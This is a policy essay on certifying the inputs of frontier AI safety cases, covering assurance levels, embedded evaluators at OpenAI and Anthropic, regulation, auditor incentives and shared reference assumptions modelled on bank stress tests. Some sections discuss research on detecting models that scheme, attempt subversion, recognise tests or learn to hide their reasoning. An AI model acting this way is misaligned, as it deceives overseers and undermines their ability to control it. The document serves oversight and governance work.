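A competent statistician could check the calculation in a day without running the model. Certifying accuracy requires a team of testers. Further access to the model helps little in certifying safety, because the weakest inputs are the figures of 200 attackers and $1 million of damage.

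The three certificates can also fail separately. If outsiders later raise the success rate to 3%, the accuracy certificate is wrong, but the safety certificate is still right because expected damage is only $6 million. Underestimating the number of attackers can make the safety certificate wrong while the other two remain right. A reader who sees only the word "certified" will probably assume it refers to the safety certificate, so the developer should include the signed statement wherever it quotes the number.

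METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that an estimate can be calculated correctly and still not be certifiable as accurate. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's three time horizons could all have received a calculation certificate because each follows from its own rule for scoring cheating, but even with this much access METR considered none of them robust, so none could have received an accuracy certificate.

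Calculation certificates are more useful for compute totals. The choice of counting rule nearly doubled the total in the invented ledger, so an outside body would settle most of the disagreement just by confirming that the developer had followed the Commission's rule. An accuracy certificate for the same total would need cloud records, reruns of part of the training, or signed receipts from the hardware.

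A private body probably should not sign safety certificates. The $10 million limit is a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and a testing laboratory has no special authority to make it. A certifier could reasonably certify that the conclusion follows from the limit and the listed risk parameters, and leave a regulator to decide whether to accept them.

### Assurance levels

The value of a certificate also depends on what the certifier accepted without checking. Suppose the developer made 350 attempts, the model succeeded in three, and the developer deleted 50 records, including those three, before handing over the rest. The certifier's calculation would be correct for the 300 records it received, but it would leave out all three successes.

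*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much trust of this kind an audit involves. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume still less,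 and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

An AAL-1 auditor of the cyber case would therefore have to state that it assumed the 300 records were complete. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out deletions. The level is independent of what the auditor certifies, so a developer could obtain an impressive-sounding safety certificate at AAL-1 that rested mostly on the developer's own word.

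Some techniques reduce the need for trust in only one respect. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model to answer them, which removes one common reason for an inflated score. But hiding the prompts doesn't prove that the tested model is the one the developer will release.

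Brundage and colleagues make several recommendations that bear directly on certificates for input estimates:

- Auditors should choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.
- Each finding should list the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when one of them no longer does.
- The company should get a chance to correct factual errors, without influence over the conclusions.
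- The public may get a redacted report, but the company's board should get the full one, as should regulators in some cases.

The automatic lapse seems particularly useful because a certificate tied to one checkpoint and one harness would end with the next update, whereas a one-year certificate would still cover a model long after its developer had changed the harness. Certifiers would have to work almost continuously, which Brundage and colleagues accept. They want automated monitoring of what changes quickly and occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance.

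They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm even if it is never released. This approach suits questions such as whether managers respond to warnings. If it were used for a single input estimate, a general verdict on the company's culture could obscure a number that someone could have checked.

### Looking inside the training run

Most outside tests have examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

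In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed that outsiders examine post-training for signs of scheming. A scheming model escapes detection in a test only if it chooses its moments well enough never to misbehave visibly and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. An earlier checkpoint may fail one of these conditions even if the finished model meets both. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

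Its training-run assessments come in three kinds, which need increasingly different skills and access.

In checkpoint evaluations, the evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests itself and send the evaluator the transcripts, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd.

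In data inspections, the evaluator looks at the training examples, reinforcement learning tasks, reward models, and records of the model's attempts. A test can show that a model schemes in an artificial situation, but only the training records can show whether the developer's training rewarded it for scheming.

In process reviews, the developer documents each change it made during the training run and what prompted it. For example, staff might notice alarming reasoning and add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but after many rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide what it is thinking. Nobody has established how many rounds are too many, and Apollo Research expects no consensus until developers start sharing these records.

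This material is hard to share because it is among the most valuable that a company owns. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as reasoning transcripts, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. It can't make an evaluator forget an algorithm, so it has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Early trials could use an old training run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

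Apollo Research also points out that these assessments can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo plans to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the demand for it. It acknowledges the weakest point, which is that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in normal training, so nobody knows how to test for one even with perfect access.

The same records would help with input estimates unrelated to scheming. A log of branches and added datasets covers abandoned runs and synthetic text. Compute-counting rules differ on both, and these are among the items outsiders know least about.

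### Testing a safety case one claim at a time

Inspectors with this much material need a way to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. The method suits safety cases, which already divide their conclusion into smaller claims. Evaluators who use it must also say which claims they couldn't check.

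Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed a day later with four claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research would test four such claims about its models. In the announcement, as thezvi quotes it, the wording differs from the original in places:

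| Apollo Research, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|
| Subversion was not incentivized during training | Training did not incentivize subversion |
| Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion |
| Subversion was never attempted during internal deployment | Models have not attempted subversion during internal use |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable |

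(The table shortens the claims about evaluations, which also mention red-teaming.) Two of the changes make the claim easier to satisfy. A claim that tests did not elicit subversion would be true even of a model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them. Reasoning can also be detectable in principle even if the company's monitors would miss it. The changes may be accidental, and Apollo Research's own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also uses "detectable". But a certifier would have to decide which version to certify.

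One clear case would refute the claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use, but verifying the claim is very hard. If an evaluator read 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. In a company with 50 million internal transcripts, that would mean up to 5,000 attempts. Provided the evaluator can recognise subversion, it could honestly certify that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, but not that the model never attempted subversion.

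### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to the announcement, as quoted by thezvi, they will have access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that monitoring systems flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists relevant code, and the model's attempts during reinforcement learning with the reward for each. This access is close to what a data inspection and a partial process review would need.

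Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk, or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad. Apollo Research can talk only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

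Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

The attestation rule applies to what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects the company from rumours, but it may also leave an unexplained gap in the public account where the evaluator's most interesting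 finding would have been.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results on such models.

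METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A broader test of the monitors, which depends on further agreement, could eventually produce evidence on recall, the input estimate that OpenAI's new safety cases most need. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compares it to contract work.

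Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say OpenAI has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right at least about the wording of the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

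Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and for giving each assessor different terms. Different terms also make the findings hard to compare, even between assessments of the same company.

The limits may already be affecting the work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo Research may be able to test the claim about training incentives for that part, but it could say very little about whether models have ever attempted subversion during internal use.

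### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models, trying to make them misbehave, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should fund them.

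Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with it in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this combination of roles. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This doesn't mean Faculty's tests will be poor, but a critical report would put the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic at some risk. Transluce does not face that risk with OpenAI.

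METR has the strongest terms of any evaluator at either company. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

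| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models and periods, selected staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run | No other runs in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | No publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
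| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical risk chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |

Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest, and may promote an evaluator as trust grows. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means that a new evaluator does its first assessments under Anthropic's veto and must satisfy Anthropic to gain the right to publish freely.

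None of these organisations has announced that it will certify a compute total. Anthropic's update lists compute among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. This is a good reason to have a certifier, because METR could confirm that a run was below a threshold without revealing the figure. However, METR is excluded from details of model architecture. If those details include the number of active parameters, METR couldn't use the formula based on parameters and tokens, and would have to calculate from chip hours alone.

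Capability estimates are closer to what the evaluators do, since METR and SecureBio both review Anthropic's Risk Reports. Based on Brundage and colleagues' descriptions, METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, while the OpenAI pilots look more like AAL-1 with some unusually good access.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses access. Since developers must also document their training compute, the Commission can use these powers to check both compute totals and capability estimates. But these are powers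 to investigate, and the Act doesn't require developers to get either kind of number certified before release.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. Two other California bills from 2025 proposed parts of a certification system. As introduced, SB 813 would have private organisations, chosen by the state's attorney general, certify that developers take heightened care to prevent injury and damage. Certified developers would get a defence against some lawsuits. The certificate would cover a developer's care as a whole, so it could be valid even if a particular test score was wrong. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, which would show who they are, but a registered auditor might still check only arithmetic.

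The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promised to monitor their models' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses their safety practices, NPR reported. Because the promise concerns practices, a company could keep it without having anyone check a compute total or a capability estimate. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

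Without a binding standard, what outsiders learn depends on contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI, as late as 5 October, wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Even so, METR states in its published note on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the note.

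### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The standard warning about letting companies choose their own evaluators comes from credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a more lenient rival, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed in value. AI developers now choose their own evaluators and pay at least one of them, Accenture.

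The comparison with the agencies is weaker for non-profits that refuse payment, but it still applies. Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement for its larger assessment in 2027, and an evaluator without access has little to report. The need for access can therefore lead to leniency much as fees can, but without a payment to disclose.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between industry and audit work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so part of this is under way. They also recommend tiered accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.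 This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Whether the threat of losing a licence deters an auditor from signing false certificates depends on how much other business it has and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from each of ten clients and expects to keep each for five years. Signing one false certificate to keep a client is worth $10 million, while losing its licence would cost it all ten clients' fees, or $100 million. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of catching the false certificate and would then revoke the licence, the expected loss is also $10 million. If rechecks catch 30% of false certificates, the expected loss rises to $30 million, which is more than the auditor gains by signing.

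Auditors have only a handful of potential clients in frontier AI. An auditor with four of them would risk $40 million, but with a 10% chance of detection its expected loss would be $4 million, much less than the $10 million gain. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but if it covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, each evaluator would depend on a single client, and the threat of losing its licence would deter it much less. Fines could deter evaluators instead, although a small non-profit couldn't pay a large one.

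Independent funding would deal with the incentive more directly. Developers could pay a levy to a regulator, which would then assign and pay the auditors, so no company could reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. Brundage and colleagues say that people should urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. However, a company has less reason to share its most sensitive information with auditors it didn't choose.

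Penalties also need to depend on what the auditor certified. An auditor that certifies a wrong calculation has been careless or dishonest, but one that certifies a 1% success rate may have done excellent work and still be wrong a month later because someone built a better harness. If auditors were penalized for every such error, they would certify only very loose limits, or nothing. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A fair rule would punish false statements about what the auditor examined, but not honest errors about the model.

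The shortage of qualified people limits all of these remedies. When two METR staff and a third researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Accenture has the money to grow faster than the non-profits can. That may be the best argument for temporarily accepting its conflict of interest, provided that someone else repeats a sample of its tests.

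### Whether companies act on the findings

There is little evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations, but OpenAI responded to one in 2026. The UK's AISI found a problem with the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious bypass. However, AISI was not able to run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

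OpenAI says it acted on the finding. But the public received a different configuration from the one AISI had tested, so any certificate based on AISI's test would already have lapsed on the day of release. Under a rule that no certificate carries over to a changed model, OpenAI would have had to either wait for a retest or release the model without one and say so.

Transluce's second assessment, planned to run for about eight weeks in early 2027, should include information on how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release a model. That would let an outsider compare what OpenAI learned from its evaluations with what it then did.

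## Reference assumptions for comparing safety cases

Even if outside bodies have certified every input estimate in two developers' safety cases, a regulator may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous, because each developer chose its own attack rate, test budget and control group. Reference assumptions are values or methods that everyone agrees in advance to use, which would let people compare safety cases on the same basis.

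### Which inputs developers could share

| Kind of input | Examples | Reason to share it or not |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The rule for counting compute, tokens per attempt, the treatment of cheating, what a control group may use | Share: often there is no true answer, only a convention |
| Facts about the world | Attempts a year, baseline success rate, harm per success, yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency | Share: they are the same whichever model the developer is testing |
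| Properties of a model and its release | Uplift, test scores, monitor recall, the share of attackers that safeguards stop, who can get access | Keep separate: a comparison is supposed to reveal these differences |

Sharing facts about the world would also save effort. Murray and colleagues recruited only nine cybersecurity experts for their ransomware model. If ten developers each wanted a panel of that size, they would compete for the same few people. One joint panel could be larger, and an outside body would have to check its work only once.

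The number of attempts a year is harder to classify than the table makes it look, because it could count everyone who tries the crime or only those who try it with a particular model. The total doesn't depend on the developer, but the share who use one model depends on who can get access to it. A developer that sells only to vetted companies, for example, should have fewer criminals among its users. So all safety cases should use the same total, and each developer should argue separately for the share who use its model.

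### How a shared attack rate can reverse a ranking

Take two developers who assess the same kind of attack and agree that 1% of attempts succeed without AI. Developer A assumes 100 attempts a year and measures an uplift ratio of 1.5. Developer B assumes 20 attempts and measures a ratio of 3. Using the formula for extra successes a year (attempts × baseline × (uplift − 1)):

A: 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5

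B: 20 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.4

B's model looks slightly safer. If both developers use 50 attempts, the ranking reverses:

A: 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25

B: 50 × 0.01 × 2 = 1.0

B's model now adds four times as many successes as A's, and would at any shared number of attempts, because that number cancels out of the ratio. The reference value for the attack rate can therefore be badly wrong without changing the ranking. But its accuracy matters if a regulator applies an absolute limit. With a limit of 0.5 extra successes a year, A's model is acceptable up to 100 attempts a year and B's only up to 25.

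Whether the original comparison was misleading depends on how the developers arrived at 100 and 20. If they read the same police reports and drew different conclusions, the difference has nothing to do with their models. But if B's vetting keeps most criminals out, B's release may well add less harm than A's. The shared figure shows which model would be more dangerous if the same people used it, which still matters to a regulator because B could relax its vetting or a thief could steal the model.

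A shared attack rate doesn't make two safety cases comparable if the developers measured uplift differently. Suppose A's control group could use an older public model that already doubles the success rate, while B's had only the internet. Compared with the internet alone, A's model multiplies the success rate by 1.5 × 2 = 3, the same as B's. The fourfold difference came entirely from the control groups. A 1% baseline is therefore of little use as a reference without a description of what the people it applies to could use.

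Sampling error also remains. If each developer's trial were as imprecise as the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a biology laboratory, an estimate that B's uplift ratio is twice A's would have a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 4.9 times, so it would be uncertain which model had the higher ratio.

### What the EU's Code of Practice provides

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. With so few companies, agreeing on common figures should be manageable.

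The Code has its own kind of reference, the "safe reference model". A developer can give a model this status for a particular risk, such as cyber attacks, under three conditions:

- the model has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025;
- the developer has enough information about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards;
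- there is no other reasonable ground for thinking that the risk is unacceptable.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the developer may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" if it foresees no materially different way for that model to cause the harm. The other model must also score no more than negligibly higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A developer with such a model need not update its safety report every six months or publish a summary of the report.

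A comparison like this needs no figure for attempts or baseline success, since both cancel out when the two models face the same attackers. But if the older model was wrongly judged acceptable, the comparison repeats that mistake, and a model from before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. Relying on benchmarks is another weakness. If both models score 98%, the new one passes, even though it might be much better at tasks harder than any in the test.

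Small increases could add up if each model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a model released after July 2025 can serve as a reference only once it has completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment under the exemption would not qualify.

The scheme doesn't help much to compare companies. A developer must know a reference model in detail, so it will usually pick one of its own. Two developers could each show that their latest model is no worse than their previous one, and a regulator still wouldn't know which company's latest model was safer.

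The Code also recognises facts about the world as a separate kind of evidence, which it calls "model-independent information". Developers gather it from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and panels of experts. Developers may share evaluation methods and infrastructure, but each has to collect this information itself and may reach a different figure. They can also express the resulting risk in different forms, such as a "moderate" rating or a probability distribution over damage in euros.

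For the theft of models, the Code comes closer to a reference assumption. It requires developers' security to withstand at least a standard non-state attacker, roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This attacker already has major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. Capability tests have no such common attacker, because each developer only has to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in its own risk scenarios. A standard attacker with a stated budget would make those tests easier to compare.

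The AI Office receives the safety reports with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public gets summaries at most. The Office can therefore notice that one developer has assumed 100 attempts for a crime and another has assumed 20 for the same crime. But none of these provisions requires anyone to certify a figure for several developers to use.

### Standards for outside assessments

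Different methods also make outside assessors' results hard to compare. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum attributes this to a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Assessors design and analyse their studies differently, and the companies that hire them want different things.

Some assessors repeat the developer's tests. A slightly different prompt or setting may change the result, and assessors often can't get the same version of the model or full documentation of the original procedure. Others design their own tests, so a difference from the developer's result could come from the model or the method.

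The Forum wants assessors to standardise how they conduct, document and report their work, and to develop shared frameworks and benchmarks. It also wants testing methods to keep improving alongside slower work on formal standards. Its members are the developers under assessment, so they have an interest in keeping any standard flexible. The argument for flexibility is still reasonable, because agreement between two assessors using different methods is better evidence than agreement between two runs of one standard test, which could share a flaw.

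Even if testing were standardized, companies could respond differently to the same results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies set capability thresholds, but in different ways. xAI's and Magic's policies relied more on quantitative benchmarks than most, while Nvidia's and Cohere's paid more attention to risks in particular fields. The Code likewise lets each developer define its own risk levels. One company could therefore add safeguards after a test showed a 1% success rate, while another that accepted the same result did not.

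### Common scenarios for American banks

Bank regulators have long used shared assumptions. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to test every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed writes one recession scenario for all of them. According to the Fed's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, this year's test covered 32 banks and described the economy with 28 variables. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and share prices fall by about 58%. The test makes some allowance for differences between banks, since ten of them also face extra shocks because of their trading or custody business.

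The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the Fed turns the scenario into a capital requirement. Each bank supplies detailed data on its loans and other business. The Fed runs the data and the scenario through its own 21 models to project the bank's capital, which absorbs losses, over nine quarters. It then adds planned dividends to the fall in capital. If a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, falls to 9% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its result is 3.5%. The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold above the minimum.

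The Fed therefore uses the same facts about the world and the same methods for every bank, so only the data about each bank differ. The largest banks must also run their own tests, using the same scenario but their own models. Supervisors can then attribute any gap between the two results to the models or the data, because both tests assume the same recession.

To get projections that are "consistent and comparable across firms", the Fed accepts that its models will miss some features of individual banks and their future plans. It also assumes that no bank shrinks during the recession, so that a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending.

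The Fed repeatedly states that its scenarios are not forecasts, and the same rule would be useful for AI. A reference figure of 50 attempts a year could be a common test condition rather than a best guess. A developer whose safety case holds at 50 attempts a year would then have shown only that it holds at that rate. A government that wanted to know how much damage to expect would still need a forecast.

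AI differs from banking in ways that limit the comparison. The Federal Reserve can study how loan losses moved with unemployment in past recessions, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks that used frontier models. A bank also doesn't choose the unemployment rate in the scenario, whereas a developer that releases a very useful model may increase the number of attackers. A bank that does badly can hold more capital in proportion to the expected loss. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite a projected $708 billion in loan losses. An AI developer has no similar reserve to protect the public from a successful attack.

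### Standard and internal models in the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, deals with a closely related problem. A bank must hold more capital against risky loans than against safe ones, so someone has to decide how risky each loan is. Under the standardised approach, regulators publish a weight for each type of loan. Banks with permission from their supervisor can use internal models instead.

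For example, a loan of $100 million to a company without a credit rating normally has a standard risk weight of 100%. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank must hold $8 million of capital against it. If the bank's own model supports a weight of 50%, it needs to hold only $4 million. The bank's model may use better information, since the bank knows its customers. But the bank profits from a low weight, and regulators came to worry that banks with similar loans were reporting very different risks.

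The Committee uses two compromises that could carry over to AI. One is its "foundation" approach, in which the bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default and the regulator supplies other values, such as the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default. Similarly, an AI developer could measure uplift while an outside body supplies the attack rate.

The other compromise is a floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total under its own models can't fall below 72.5% of the standardised total. If the $100 million loan were the bank's only asset, the bank would have to hold at least $5.8 million in capital. In the ranking example, with 50 attempts as the standard, B's standard result is 1 extra success, so its developer would have to report at least 0.725 instead of its own figure of 0.4. A's developer could still report its own figure of 0.5,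 which is above A's standard result of 0.25. The regulator would then see the two models in the right order, and neither developer would have to abandon its own analysis.

The comparison with banking fails mainly because there is too little evidence to test AI risk models. Borrowers default often enough for supervisors to check a bank's predictions against what happened, but attempts to make a virus are too rare for anyone to check predictions about them in the same way. A developer would get permission to depart from the standard mostly by making good arguments for its internal risk model, which is easier than producing a good forecasting record.

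### One mistake in every safety case

If the reference figure is 50 attempts a year and the true number is 500, every developer understates its risk tenfold. In the example, a regulator with a limit of 0.5 would approve A's model at 0.25 when the real figure was 2.5. If several developers had made their own estimates, some might have been closer, and the regulator could at least have seen from the disagreement that nobody knew the true number.

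Separate estimates protect against shared errors, but probably less than it seems. Developers would consult many of the same police reports, surveys and experts, so their estimates would share some errors even without a common reference. A shared figure is also quicker to correct, because an outside body changes one number and everyone recalculates, whereas separate mistakes have to be found case by case.

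Quick recalculation helps only if developers have to act on the new result. Under the Code, a developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. That gives honest companies time to adjust, but several models could stay on the market for half a year after the reason for exempting them disappeared. That seems too long if an attack has shown that the reference model was dangerous.

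Using several reference scenarios reduces the damage from choosing the wrong one. Suppose a reference body describes two groups of attackers: 200 novices, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI, and five expert teams, each with a 20% chance. Model X makes novices six times as likely to succeed but experts only 1.1 times as likely. Model Y makes both groups twice as likely to succeed.

| Extra successes a year | Novices | Expert teams |
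|---|---|---|
| Model X | 200 × 0.001 × 5 = 1.0 | 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Model Y | 200 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.2 | 5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 |

Y would have looked five times safer than X if the body had published only the novice scenario, and X would have looked ten times safer than Y if it had published only the expert scenario. The Fed has moved toward using more than one scenario for banks with large trading portfolios. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, those banks will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss.

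### Values that go out of date

The Fed rewrites its scenario every year and updates the starting values as new economic data arrive. AI reference values might need replacing more often. If attempts double every six months, a reference value of 50 will be a quarter of the actual number after one year and a sixteenth after two. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing their chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule may be frequent enough for rules on procedure, but not for an attack rate.

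Each value therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. The Code already uses both for safety reports on a developer's most capable models. Developers normally update these reports at least every six months, and sooner if a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, or a better test undermines the original reasoning. A reference attack rate could likewise lapse after a wave of attacks, months before its expiry date.

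Frequent changes make planning harder, as banks have also complained. Starting in 2028, the Fed will average each bank's last two test results, and TNOnline reports that the Fed's reforms should cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging would be a mistake for an attack rate that is rising fast. If the rate rose from 50 to 200 in a year, the average would be 125, and every safety case would understate current risk by more than a third.

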